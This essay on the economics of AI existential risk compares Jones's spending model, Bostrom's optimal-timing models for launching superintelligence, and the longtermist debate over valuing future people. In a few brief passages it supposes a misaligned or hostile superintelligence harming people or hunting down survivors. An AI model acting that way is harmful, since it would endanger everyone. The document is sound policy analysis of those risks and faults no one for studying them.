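Jones's main conclusion is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk is justified in most cases, even for people who care nothing about future generations. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps this claim. His slides from August 2025 end with a more modest one, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is "straightforward to justify".

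### Ten years of spending and one year of sacrifice

The 1% conclusion depends on a step that looks mistaken. The model includes the full risk reduction from spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, a total of 1.58 years' worth of GDP, but it appears to count the person's lost consumption for only one year.

Jones puts the value of removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but in his baseline people pay 158% of a year's GDP to remove two-thirds of it. Dividing the total cost by the expected number of American lives saved gives more than $40 million a life, although he values a life at $10 million in the model.

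Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs each American about $8,600. On the baseline curve, this cuts the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3,000, which is worth about $3,350 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The programme therefore returns about 40 cents per dollar spent, before discounting.

The table shows the best yearly spending in Jones's model and the result the same model gives when the sacrifice counts in every year. The results for risks of 5% and 10% come from putting those numbers into Jones's equations, and he did not publish them.

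| Assumptions | Jones's version | Sacrifice counted every year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, ten years away | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | Nothing |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | Nothing |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | Nothing |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | Nothing |
| Disaster five years away | 16.9% | Nothing |
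| Disaster twenty years away | 10.2% | Nothing |
| Baseline plus one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk of 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With a ten-year wait, counting the sacrifice ten times has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's 15.8% is the right answer for someone who thinks the risk is 10%. On his other baseline assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 2.6%. Ord's estimate for AI, about 1% a decade, is below that threshold, while Evan Hubinger's, above 10% in ten years, is well above it. In a rough recalculation, only about one in seven of the random runs gives any spending.

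Counting future people raises an already enormous estimate in Jones's model, while in the corrected model, counting a single future generation raises the baseline estimate from zero to nearly 5% of GDP. Jones values each member of that generation twice as much as a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as many years left.

### What the first billions would buy

On Jones's baseline curve, a $10 billion programme cuts the risk by about 1 in 880,000. That is too little to break even, which requires a cut of 1 in 245,000 even if the disaster would kill everyone. This does not make AI safety a bad investment, because the curve is a guess and probably a poor one for small amounts. It is almost straight at that scale, so the first billion dollars achieves about as much as the fiftieth. When few people have worked on a problem, the first money normally goes to the best researchers and the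 most obvious experiments, so each dollar should achieve much more than the average dollar in a programme that costs trillions.

Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall steeply as spending rises, partly because safety measures make one another less useful. In their made-up example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. The same would apply to AI if, say, governments paid both for training methods that make models less likely to misbehave and for tests that catch those that do.

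Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides from July 2025 misdated 2023, also raises the question of how effective spending would be. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the step where Jones sets η, the effectiveness of spending, at 0.01. He notes that the simple formula gives about $1,000 per person with that value, while the full model gives 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. The full model assumes that spending is far more effective, with η at about 0.275 in the baseline. Jones presents 0.01 as a lower bound, so the two values don't contradict each other, but no data favour either.

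Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes the point more generally in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He writes that proposals to slow AI development and proposals to cap its risk both depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows. His own scenarios, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), give far larger effects than Jones's. In them, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another, while customers lose about two months' worth of service. Gan describes these results as conditional on the risk judgements he fed in, and those inputs are why such a small loss of service reduces the risk so much in his model.

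### Whether anyone could spend it well

According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, Jones puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. If all 19,874 people AI Impacts invited to its latest survey switched to safety research, that would be more than $15 million a year each. Some of the money could be spent on computing power, which modern safety experiments need in large amounts, but the government would be bidding against AI companies for the same chips. Much of the money would raise prices and salaries instead of producing more research, at least for the first few years.

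Lashkari points out that Americans knew the output they gave up in 2020 would reduce contacts between people and infections. For AI, the nature of the investment is much less clear. He also compares AI with climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the harms more concrete. US spending on climate prevention is between 0.6% and 1.2%, presumably of GDP. An official who asked for 1% for AI would be requesting about as much money on weaker evidence.

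He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development. All AI investment came to about 1% of US GDP when he wrote, so spending Jones's minimum on safety would have matched it. Most of the measures that leading researchers propose, such as requiring companies to show that a model is safe before release, would also affect how fast companies build AI. Jones takes the arrival of AI as given in this model and covers the trade-off between growth and risk in an earlier paper.

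This objection applies more strongly to a large programme than a small one. A government can pay for a few thousand researchers without much effect on the industry, but it could hardly spend $300 billion a year without changing what the companies do. That change might be desirable, but the benefit would then come from slower or different development, and the official would have to count what people lose as a result.

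Beating other uses of the money is a harder test than breaking even. Shulman and Thornley compare their package with what health systems pay for a year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the package is worth about $412 billion, just above its cost. American analysts often use $50,000, which would halve the package's value and make it fail as a whole. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis, and they believe many of the individual measures would pass anyway. A health minister might still object that, unlike her treatments, these measures are unproven.

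For AI alone, the comparison is more favorable if one accepts Ord's estimate of the risk. Spending $10 billion to remove 1% of that risk would save about 19,000 American lives on average, at roughly $520,000 each. Few safety regulations save lives at so low a cost. But the result again depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and if the reduction were a hundred times smaller, each life saved would cost $52 million.

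### Other objections and later estimates

Lashkari also questions the risk estimates. He cites framing effects, overconfidence and people's habit of exaggerating small probabilities, and quotes two critics of the AI Impacts survey. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, complained that many of its questions take the perspective of people who already worry about extinction. This objection barely affects Jones's baseline of 1%, which is well below the survey's answers. It matters more for a corrected version of the model, which supports action only at a higher risk.

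*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. If some misaligned systems would leave people alone, the probability of death that is multiplied by the value of a life should be lower than the probability of misalignment. Survey respondents who estimated the probability of extinction should already have allowed for this, though perhaps not all did.

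Lashkari's remaining doubts are about the form of Jones's model, which treats the risk as a known probability and the decision as one made only once. A society unsure of the probabilities might reasonably give extra weight to the worse ones, which would raise spending. It would also learn over time, which favours starting with a moderate programme over either of Jones's extremes, nothing and 15.8% of GDP.

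Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* is even higher than Jones's minimum. They find that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the 1% probability they attribute to the sceptic Yann LeCun. But they assume the payment removes the risk completely. Their planner also pays and benefits forever, so the result counts later generations and doesn't support the claim that people alive today would want to spend so much for their own sake.

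### What governments spend now

Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Current spending is hard to determine. Shulman and Thornley put the world's spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. They cite Ord's estimate that governments and all other sources spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. They also mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation in 2023.

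The total has very probably grown. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, a large sum compared with Ord's figures even if spread over several years. Not all of it counts as spending on catastrophe, because the taskforce was also meant to help Britain build its own AI and the institute also works on ordinary crime. Companies' own safety work is even harder to count. In Gan's scenario, an AI company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research. That share is an assumption, but at that rate a company that spent $20 billion a year on computing would spend $1 billion of it on safety, ten times Shulman and Thornley's figure for the whole world.

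If current spending is roughly $100 million a year, the $10 billion programme would multiply it by ten, to $1 billion a year, and Jones's minimum would multiply it by about 3,000. The $10 billion programme would be about the size of a mid-sized federal research programme and would cost each American about $3 a year, about 1/300 of Jones's minimum.

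## What slower AI would cost people alive today

A research grant costs the public little more than the money the government spends. A pause on building more powerful AI, or a licensing rule strict enough to hold new models back, also delays any benefits those models would bring. A full appraisal has to count that loss, which falls on the same living people the policy aims to protect.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that advanced AI would prevent one in ten of the roughly 3 million deaths in the United States each year and raise economic growth by one percentage point for a decade, and that a pause would delay both benefits by a year. The delay would lead to 300,000 deaths, a loss of $4.3 trillion at $14.2 million per life. Most of those people would be old, so counting years of life instead of deaths would roughly halve that figure. Americans would also be about 1% poorer for ten years,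 which adds about $3.1 trillion. To justify the total loss of $7.4 trillion, counting deaths, the pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 650. That is about 15% of Ord's estimate of AI risk for a decade, and about 740 times the reduction needed to justify a $10 billion research programme on the same assumptions.

The cost of slowing AI depends on what the policy stops. New drugs still have to go through years of trials, so a one-year pause in AI development may delay them by less than a year. A pause on the largest general models could also leave specialised drug-design software unaffected. But if the benefits of AI are as large as its enthusiasts expect, an appraisal that counts only people alive today can favour faster development.

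### Jones on growth and extinction

Two years before his model of safety spending, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. A journal published the final version in 2024. In his first model, each year of using AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones describes the risk figure as "completely made up". People should keep using AI as long as

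growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the last term is measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. At the start, 1% × 6 is 6%, which is below 10%, so people go ahead. As they get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

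How long people should use the AI depends on μ, the term in the Ramsey rule for how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If μ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. The μ of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommended to the UK Treasury gives about 13 years and a 13% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people shouldn't start at all for any of these values of μ.

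Rich and poor people would disagree about how much risk to accept, which the average doesn't show. With μ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. That person would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse.

In Jones's second model, people decide once whether to adopt an AI that might kill everyone immediately. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in exchange for growth of 10% a year, or for unlimited consumption straight away.

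| μ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubles | Unlimited consumption, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption, lifespan doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When μ is above 1, the wellbeing people can get from consumption has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of death. Longer life can justify a larger risk because it gives people more years to enjoy what they have. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year, who also discounts her own future by 1% a year, values the rest of her life at 1 ÷ 2%, or 50 years. If AI halves her annual chance of dying, that becomes 1 ÷ 1.5%, or about 67 years. She would accept up to a 25% risk of immediate death for that gain, even if her income never rose.

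Doubling everyone's lifespan is a large assumption, but a smaller gain would still justify some risk. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and by the same calculation, ten more years would justify a risk of 14%. The answer therefore depends more on the estimate of what AI might do for medicine than on the growth forecast, unless μ is close to 1.

Growiec and Prettner, whose own model uses the same kind of formula, urge caution about μ in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Economists use μ to describe how people spread their spending over time, which may reveal little about how careful people would be with humanity's survival. Jones adds that his models treat the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Many people think extinction is much worse and would accept less risk than the table shows.

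Jones's model also leaves out waiting until AI is safer, though he says waiting may be best. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known advocates of protecting future generations from extinction, argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity's survival more likely. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive today and reaches a very different conclusion. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks AI far more capable than humans could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

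In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

1,400 × (1 − risk of extinction) > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If people gained only 20 years, they should still accept a risk of up to 33%.

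That model allows only a launch now or never. In the next, people can wait while researchers make the system safer, but some of them die in the meantime. The best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(d₀ − d₁) ÷ (d₀ + r)

where d₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5%), d₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 10.5% and the best moment comes when the risk is down to 19%. At that point, another year's wait would cut the risk by about two percentage points, and the deaths during that year would cancel out the gain.

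Slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting does little to reduce the risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch if it is below 69%. Fast progress also keeps the wait short. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, they should launch after about four years, when it is down to 3%.

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time, and the table shows their effect. The waiting times are his and assume a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Most of the percentages come from putting his assumptions into his formulas.

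| What the model includes | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never to launch | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Plus diminishing returns to extra years | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The last row takes into account that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. People are more cautious in this case, but they still launch AI that has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

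Discounting greatly changes the now-or-never column because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At 3%, a life of any length is worth at most 33 undiscounted years. At the American government's 7% rate, the highest risk worth taking falls to 26%, if nothing else changes. The high official rate therefore weakens the case for speed, although it also makes safety research harder to justify.

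How long people would live after launch matters as much. If they could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, the formula would imply waiting until the risk fell to 6%, which would take almost 20 years from a starting risk of 50%. Nobody has the strong evidence an official would need to use 1,400 years in an appraisal.

People of different ages would also choose differently. By the same formula, if the risk falls by a tenth a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch once the risk is down to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch. He points out that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster.

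Bostrom's more detailed models split the wait into the time before developers can build such a system and the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can test the real thing and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in the first weeks or months, then at 25%, and eventually at 2%. The best pause once the system exists is often a few months or a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach that point, getting there sooner is better in many of the scenarios.

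Basing release on test results would be better than setting a fixed date, because developers could release a system that keeps passing and hold back one that keeps failing. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Medical progress made without superintelligence would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if doctors could soon slow ageing by 90%, waiting 50 years would lead to fewer deaths than waiting 10 years would now.

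### What the critics say

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, found Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and also most of what living people want. He and many others care about people who will live after them, but Bostrom counts only the length and quality of people's own lives. Bostrom does discuss people who want their children to live well, but he answers that others want the same for their parents, so these wishes roughly cancel out. That answer doesn't cover someone who simply wants humanity to continue.

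This objection is particularly damaging if Bostrom's paper is to serve as a cost-benefit analysis, because such an analysis values a risk by what people would pay to avoid it, not by its effect on their life expectancy. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, a cost-benefit analysis based on people's own valuations would reject most of the gambles in Bostrom's models. Nobody seems to have carefully surveyed people on this question.

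Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't require consent either. A policy passes if its total gains exceed its total losses, even if millions of people would have voted against it. Governments rely on elections and courts to make up for this, but neither gives people in other countries a vote.

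Some readers who debated the paper online also objected that a badly controlled superintelligence, or one that served a few powerful people, could leave everyone else worse off than dead. The models treat death as the worst outcome and give the long life to everybody. Other readers wanted Bostrom to estimate the chance that ordinary biotechnology will extend life in the next few decades, instead of considering it only as a variation.

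Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of people who die. Another reader noticed that a plan certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would then score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost nobody would accept the first plan. Jones had pointed to the same weakness in his own model. This is a reason to distrust both models when the risk is high, but it is less of a problem for risks of 1% or so.

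Bostrom told his critics that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he doesn't think it is the whole truth. He also said voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to living foreigners. His opponents answered that governments plan decades ahead on climate and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. Both sides are partly right, because governments do give later generations some weight, but mostly when they assume those generations will exist.

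Bostrom is more careful about policy than the surgery comparison suggests. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to focus on the exact numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timeline. Häggström objects to the paper's restriction to people alive today, calling it "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the recommendations if anyone challenged them.

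### Research and delay

Safety research and delay both aim to make AI safer, but the case for research is far stronger in Bostrom's models. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people in the basic model wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. If better research makes the risk halve each year, they wait 3.9 years and launch at 3%. They get the new medicines five and a half years sooner and are much less likely to die because of the launch. Even where launching at once is best in the models, any research that lowered the risk beforehand would be a gain.

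So someone who wants AI as soon as possible and someone who wants a pause can both support the $10 billion programme. They may still disagree about spending on the scale of Jones's 1% of GDP, which would probably slow AI development too.

The case for delay depends on its length and timing. On the made-up figures at the start of this section, a three-month hold for testing before release costs about $1.8 trillion and must cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 2,600 to be justified. If the risk is 1% and testing reduces it at Bostrom's early rate of 70% a year, three months removes about a quarter of the risk. That is a reduction of 1 in 385, far more than the hold needs. A one-year pause before the system exists, when he assumes that the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year, would reduce it by at most 1 in 1,000, less than the 1 in 650 needed to justify the pause.

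If the risk is 10%, the early pause removes at least 1 in 200 and passes. But the result reverses again if the benefits of AI are as large as Bostrom assumes, because a year's delay must then cut the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. Two officials who count only people alive today could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pause if one expects AI to prevent a tenth of deaths and the other expects it to prevent almost all of them.

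A pause can also fail in practice. Bostrom warns that if governments pause too early and nothing bad happens, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends. He prefers that a leading company use its head start for extra tests, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, which limits how much safety a company can gain this way.

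Bostrom thinks a licence that allows release only once a system meets a safety standard might be better than a ban in theory, but he doubts that officials could define the standard precisely enough. Reporting rules like California's avoid most of this problem because companies can keep building and selling models while they comply. An official who appraises a licence should state how long a typical model would have to wait and whether medical uses would be exempt, since how much people lose from the delay depends mostly on those two details.

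## What counting future people would add

In Nick Bostrom's 2026 models, which count only people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about six months' delay. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) counted everyone who might ever live, which made the same cut worth a delay of more than ten million years.

### How many people could live

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. If an advanced civilisation instead used the stars' energy to run simulated minds on computers, the number would be about 10^38. Each second of delay in settling all those stars would therefore lose more than ten trillion possible lives on the lower figure and about 10^29 on the higher one.

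Bostrom argued that even a tiny change in the chance of ever settling space matters more than the date, although these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-percentage-point increase in that chance would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Any delay that people could cause today would last years or decades.

The argument requires that later lives count about as much as ours. Bostrom thinks it can still hold with some discounting, but a constant rate would have to be tiny. At 0.1% a year, the rate Nicholas Stern used to account for the risk of extinction, a life 100,000 years from now counts about 10^43 times less than a life today, so even 10^38 people living then would together count for less than one person today.

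Jason Matheny, an economist, made a more modest estimate in a 2007 paper on asteroids. His sum went roughly as follows:

1. Humanity might last another 1.6 million years, with a steady 10 billion people. That is 1.6 × 10^16 years of life.
2. The chance that an asteroid ends all this in the next century is about one in a million. A defence system would remove half of it, an assumption that AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* also uses. On average, the system would save 8 billion years of life.
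3. The system would cost $20 billion, or $2.50 for each year of life, the figure that the Lifeboat Foundation reported.

People alive when the asteroid struck would lose about 40 years of life each. If only those people are counted, the same system costs about $100,000 per year of life saved, roughly the most that American analysts usually accept for a medical treatment. Counting future people as well makes the system 40,000 times more cost-effective.

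### The objection that the argument proves too much

An analyst could apply the break-even formula for AI to Matheny's figure of 1.6 × 10^16 future years of life, which equals 200 trillion lives of 80 years. At $14.2 million each, with no discounting, those lives are worth about $2.8 sextillion. A $10 billion safety programme would then pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 280 billion, compared with 1 in 136,000 when only Americans' deaths count. The same calculation would justify the United States spending its entire annual output to cut the risk by 1 in 93 million.

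RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a similar result for asteroid defence. A calculation by the writer Bryan Walsh, which values each life at only $50,000, implies that the world could sensibly spend up to $750 trillion a year on it, more than nine times the world's annual output.

Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". They write that a government that followed it might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. It could also build colonies whose residents would live cut off from everyone else, trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on Social Security, medical care, parks and sport, since none of these does much to prevent extinction. They think voters would not accept these policies.

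They also object to a shortcut in Matheny's paper. He counted future people to get a very low cost per year of life, then compared it with the prices governments pay for ordinary medicine. Governments set those prices for treatments that help living patients. If governments funded everything that passed Matheny's test, it would cost far more than most voters would accept.

### What citizens would pay for people not yet born

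Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and also spend whatever citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future people, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. If 330 million Americans would give an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges where survivors of a disaster could shelter and later rebuild. They say longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than people would pay, partly because voters who suspected them of wanting this might shut them out altogether.

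The idea builds on Posner and Sunstein (2017), who argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that people lose something when the world violates their moral commitments, and that the best available measure of the loss is what they would pay to prevent it. In their example, a man named John suffers when dolphins suffer. A rule that protects dolphins therefore benefits him too, and an agency should count that benefit.

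American agencies have occasionally done this:

- In a 2010 rule on access to public buildings, the Justice Department pointed out that if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay just pennies each for better access, the benefits would exceed the costs.
- For a 2012 rule against prison rape, the department used a survey in which Americans outside prison would pay more than $300,000 to prevent one case.
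- In 1989, a federal appeals court struck down the Interior Department's method for valuing damage to nature because it ignored what people would pay for wild places to go on existing, whether or not they ever visited them. The department later accepted that this "existence value" matters.

When the Environmental Protection Agency wrote rules to stop power plants from sucking in fish, critics said the public's concern for fish would justify much stricter limits, but the agency kept the rules flexible. Posner and Sunstein think an agency that gives such concern no value may be acting arbitrarily, and therefore unlawfully.

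None of these cases involved people who might never exist. Existence value comes closest, since someone can value humanity surviving to 2200 without expecting to be alive then, much as she can value a wilderness she doesn't plan to visit. Officials with no survey to rely on could follow the wheelchair rule by working out how much the average citizen would have to be willing to pay for a refuge to be worthwhile, then asking whether that amount is plausible.

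Posner and Sunstein would exclude some of what people are willing to pay, though. They count a person's willingness to pay only if she would feel a loss herself. They would exclude someone who has no feeling for dolphins but would pay to protect them purely on principle, and they might also exclude a longtermist who reached her view by calculation. Shulman and Thornley reply that on some accounts of welfare, a person is worse off whenever the world isn't as she wants it to be, whatever she feels.

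Shulman and Thornley point out that future people won't pay for a refuge built now, so the usual worry about counting altruism, that it ignores the taxes other people pay, doesn't apply here. They add that charities might not be enough, because many people will contribute only if they know others are contributing too.

The amount is the weakest part of the proposal. The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result, and surveys that ask people to price moral goods have many critics. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people answering them are partly buying the satisfaction of giving. If so, they might offer the same $5 for a refuge that holds a hundred people as for one that holds a million.

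There is better evidence that people's opinions can change. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped people out. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. But respondents did not have to give anything up to agree that extinction is uniquely bad, and the change may not last beyond the questionnaire.

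### Toby Ord's replies

Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, disputed the overshoot objection in comments on the online version of their paper. He argued that many moral views make extinction especially bad without demanding huge sacrifices. Some are based on ties to the past, so a person might feel bound to about 10,000 earlier generations and not want to belong to the one that breaks the chain. Others are based on concern for the future but limit what anyone has to give up. Most people believe that everyone matters equally wherever they were born, but don't conclude that a government should ruin its own citizens to help foreigners. Ord thinks the same limits can apply to people born later.

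Toby Ord's own recommendations are not extreme. In *The Precipice* (2020), he suggested that the world spend at least 100 times more on reducing existential risks, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps 1% of world output in the longer term. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American output a year.

Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't justify excessive spending, but objected that they give officials no rule for deciding how much a programme must cut the risk for each billion dollars it costs. The objection is fair for the duty to earlier generations, which doesn't specify how much to spend, and for altruistic willingness to pay until someone measures it.

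Ord also doubted that the cost-benefit argument alone would persuade governments to spend enough. The same package would have roughly 25 times smaller benefits in Britain, which has a smaller population and places a lower value on preventing a death. Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are hard to reach, and that if the case depends on them, it is harder to claim that nobody needs to go beyond cost-benefit analysis. Thornley agreed, but took some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, which was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone and became more so once other countries joined.

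Ord also objected on political grounds. He wrote that cost-benefit language works on civil servants making fairly routine choices but has little effect on voters and politicians, many of whom find it boring or even repellent. An appeal to future generations may move them more. Thornley replied that he and Shulman were proposing a test for which programmes to fund, and that advocates could use other arguments to get those programmes funded. This settles much of the dispute, because a minister could defend a safety programme by appealing to future generations, provided that its cost also passed the test.

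Ord and Thornley still disagreed about whether governments may act ahead of public opinion. Ord thinks elected politicians may act on moral grounds before the public agrees, as some did over slavery. Thornley thinks citizens may campaign for whatever they like, but a government is wrong to impose heavy costs far beyond what people would pay.

### Doubts about the size of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the numbers themselves. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who fear extinction this century often assume a very long future, and that the two beliefs fit together badly. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

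v × (1 − r) ÷ r

and removing a share f of this century's risk adds f × v. Removing all of it is therefore worth only one extra century, whatever r is, because the danger returns when the century ends.

Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century and humanity were certain to survive this century, it would last six centuries on average, including the current one. With a constant population of 10 billion, those six centuries would contain 15 times as many years of life as people alive today have left. Counting future people would therefore multiply the benefit by about 15, compared with 40,000 in Matheny's calculation.

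The figures become enormous again if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about a million years. Many longtermists believe that the present is unusually dangerous, but Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting a lasting fall in risk, such as the settlement of other planets. AI might be another reason, since a safe superintelligence could help to prevent other disasters. But that is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist, and few officials would base a budget on it.

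Thorstad has also criticised longtermists for assuming that the population will stay large, when birth rates in many countries are already too low to keep it steady. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, respond to Derek Parfit, who compared a world without a catastrophe, one in which 99% of people die and one in which everyone dies. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was by far the greater. Alexandrie and Eden answer that in standard population models, other programmes have lasting benefits too. A child saved by a vaccine may have descendants in every later century, so a longtermist can't assume that preventing extinction is the best use of her money.

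Even a smaller future could change the answer for expensive policies, as one extra generation did in the corrected version of Charles Jones's model.

### Policies on which the two counts disagree

The last column of the table uses Matheny's long future, counts people everywhere and doesn't discount.

| Policy or outcome | Counting people alive today | Counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of AI safety research | Worthwhile on most risk estimates | Worthwhile |
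| Refuge for 10,000 people, at $1.65 billion a year for ten years | Returns about 16 cents per dollar | Worthwhile if it gives even a small chance of recovery |
| 1% of US GDP a year for ten years | Must cut the risk by about 1 in 590 | Must cut the risk by about 1 in 930 million |
| Delay that cuts extinction risk by one point | Worth about six months, if AI would bring very long lives | Worth millions of years on Bostrom's figures |
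| Preventing nuclear war | High priority | Lower priority than AI and pandemics |
| People live on without control of their future | No deaths to count | Could be nearly as bad as extinction |

The refuge does badly in the first count because it saves few people. Ten thousand lives at $14.2 million each are worth $142 billion, but only if a catastrophe happens, and on Ord's figures the chance of that is 1.85% in a decade. Including altruistic willingness to pay would therefore improve the result more for the refuge than for AI safety research, which mostly passes the cost-benefit test without it. A refuge would protect people better from a pandemic than from a hostile AI system, which could search for the survivors.

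Nuclear war is the one risk that becomes a lower priority when future people are counted. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that it permanently ends humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. With a fixed budget, a longtermist government would probably move money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley add that a nuclear war could leave the world less able to cope with other dangers, which narrows the gap in priority between nuclear war and those two risks.

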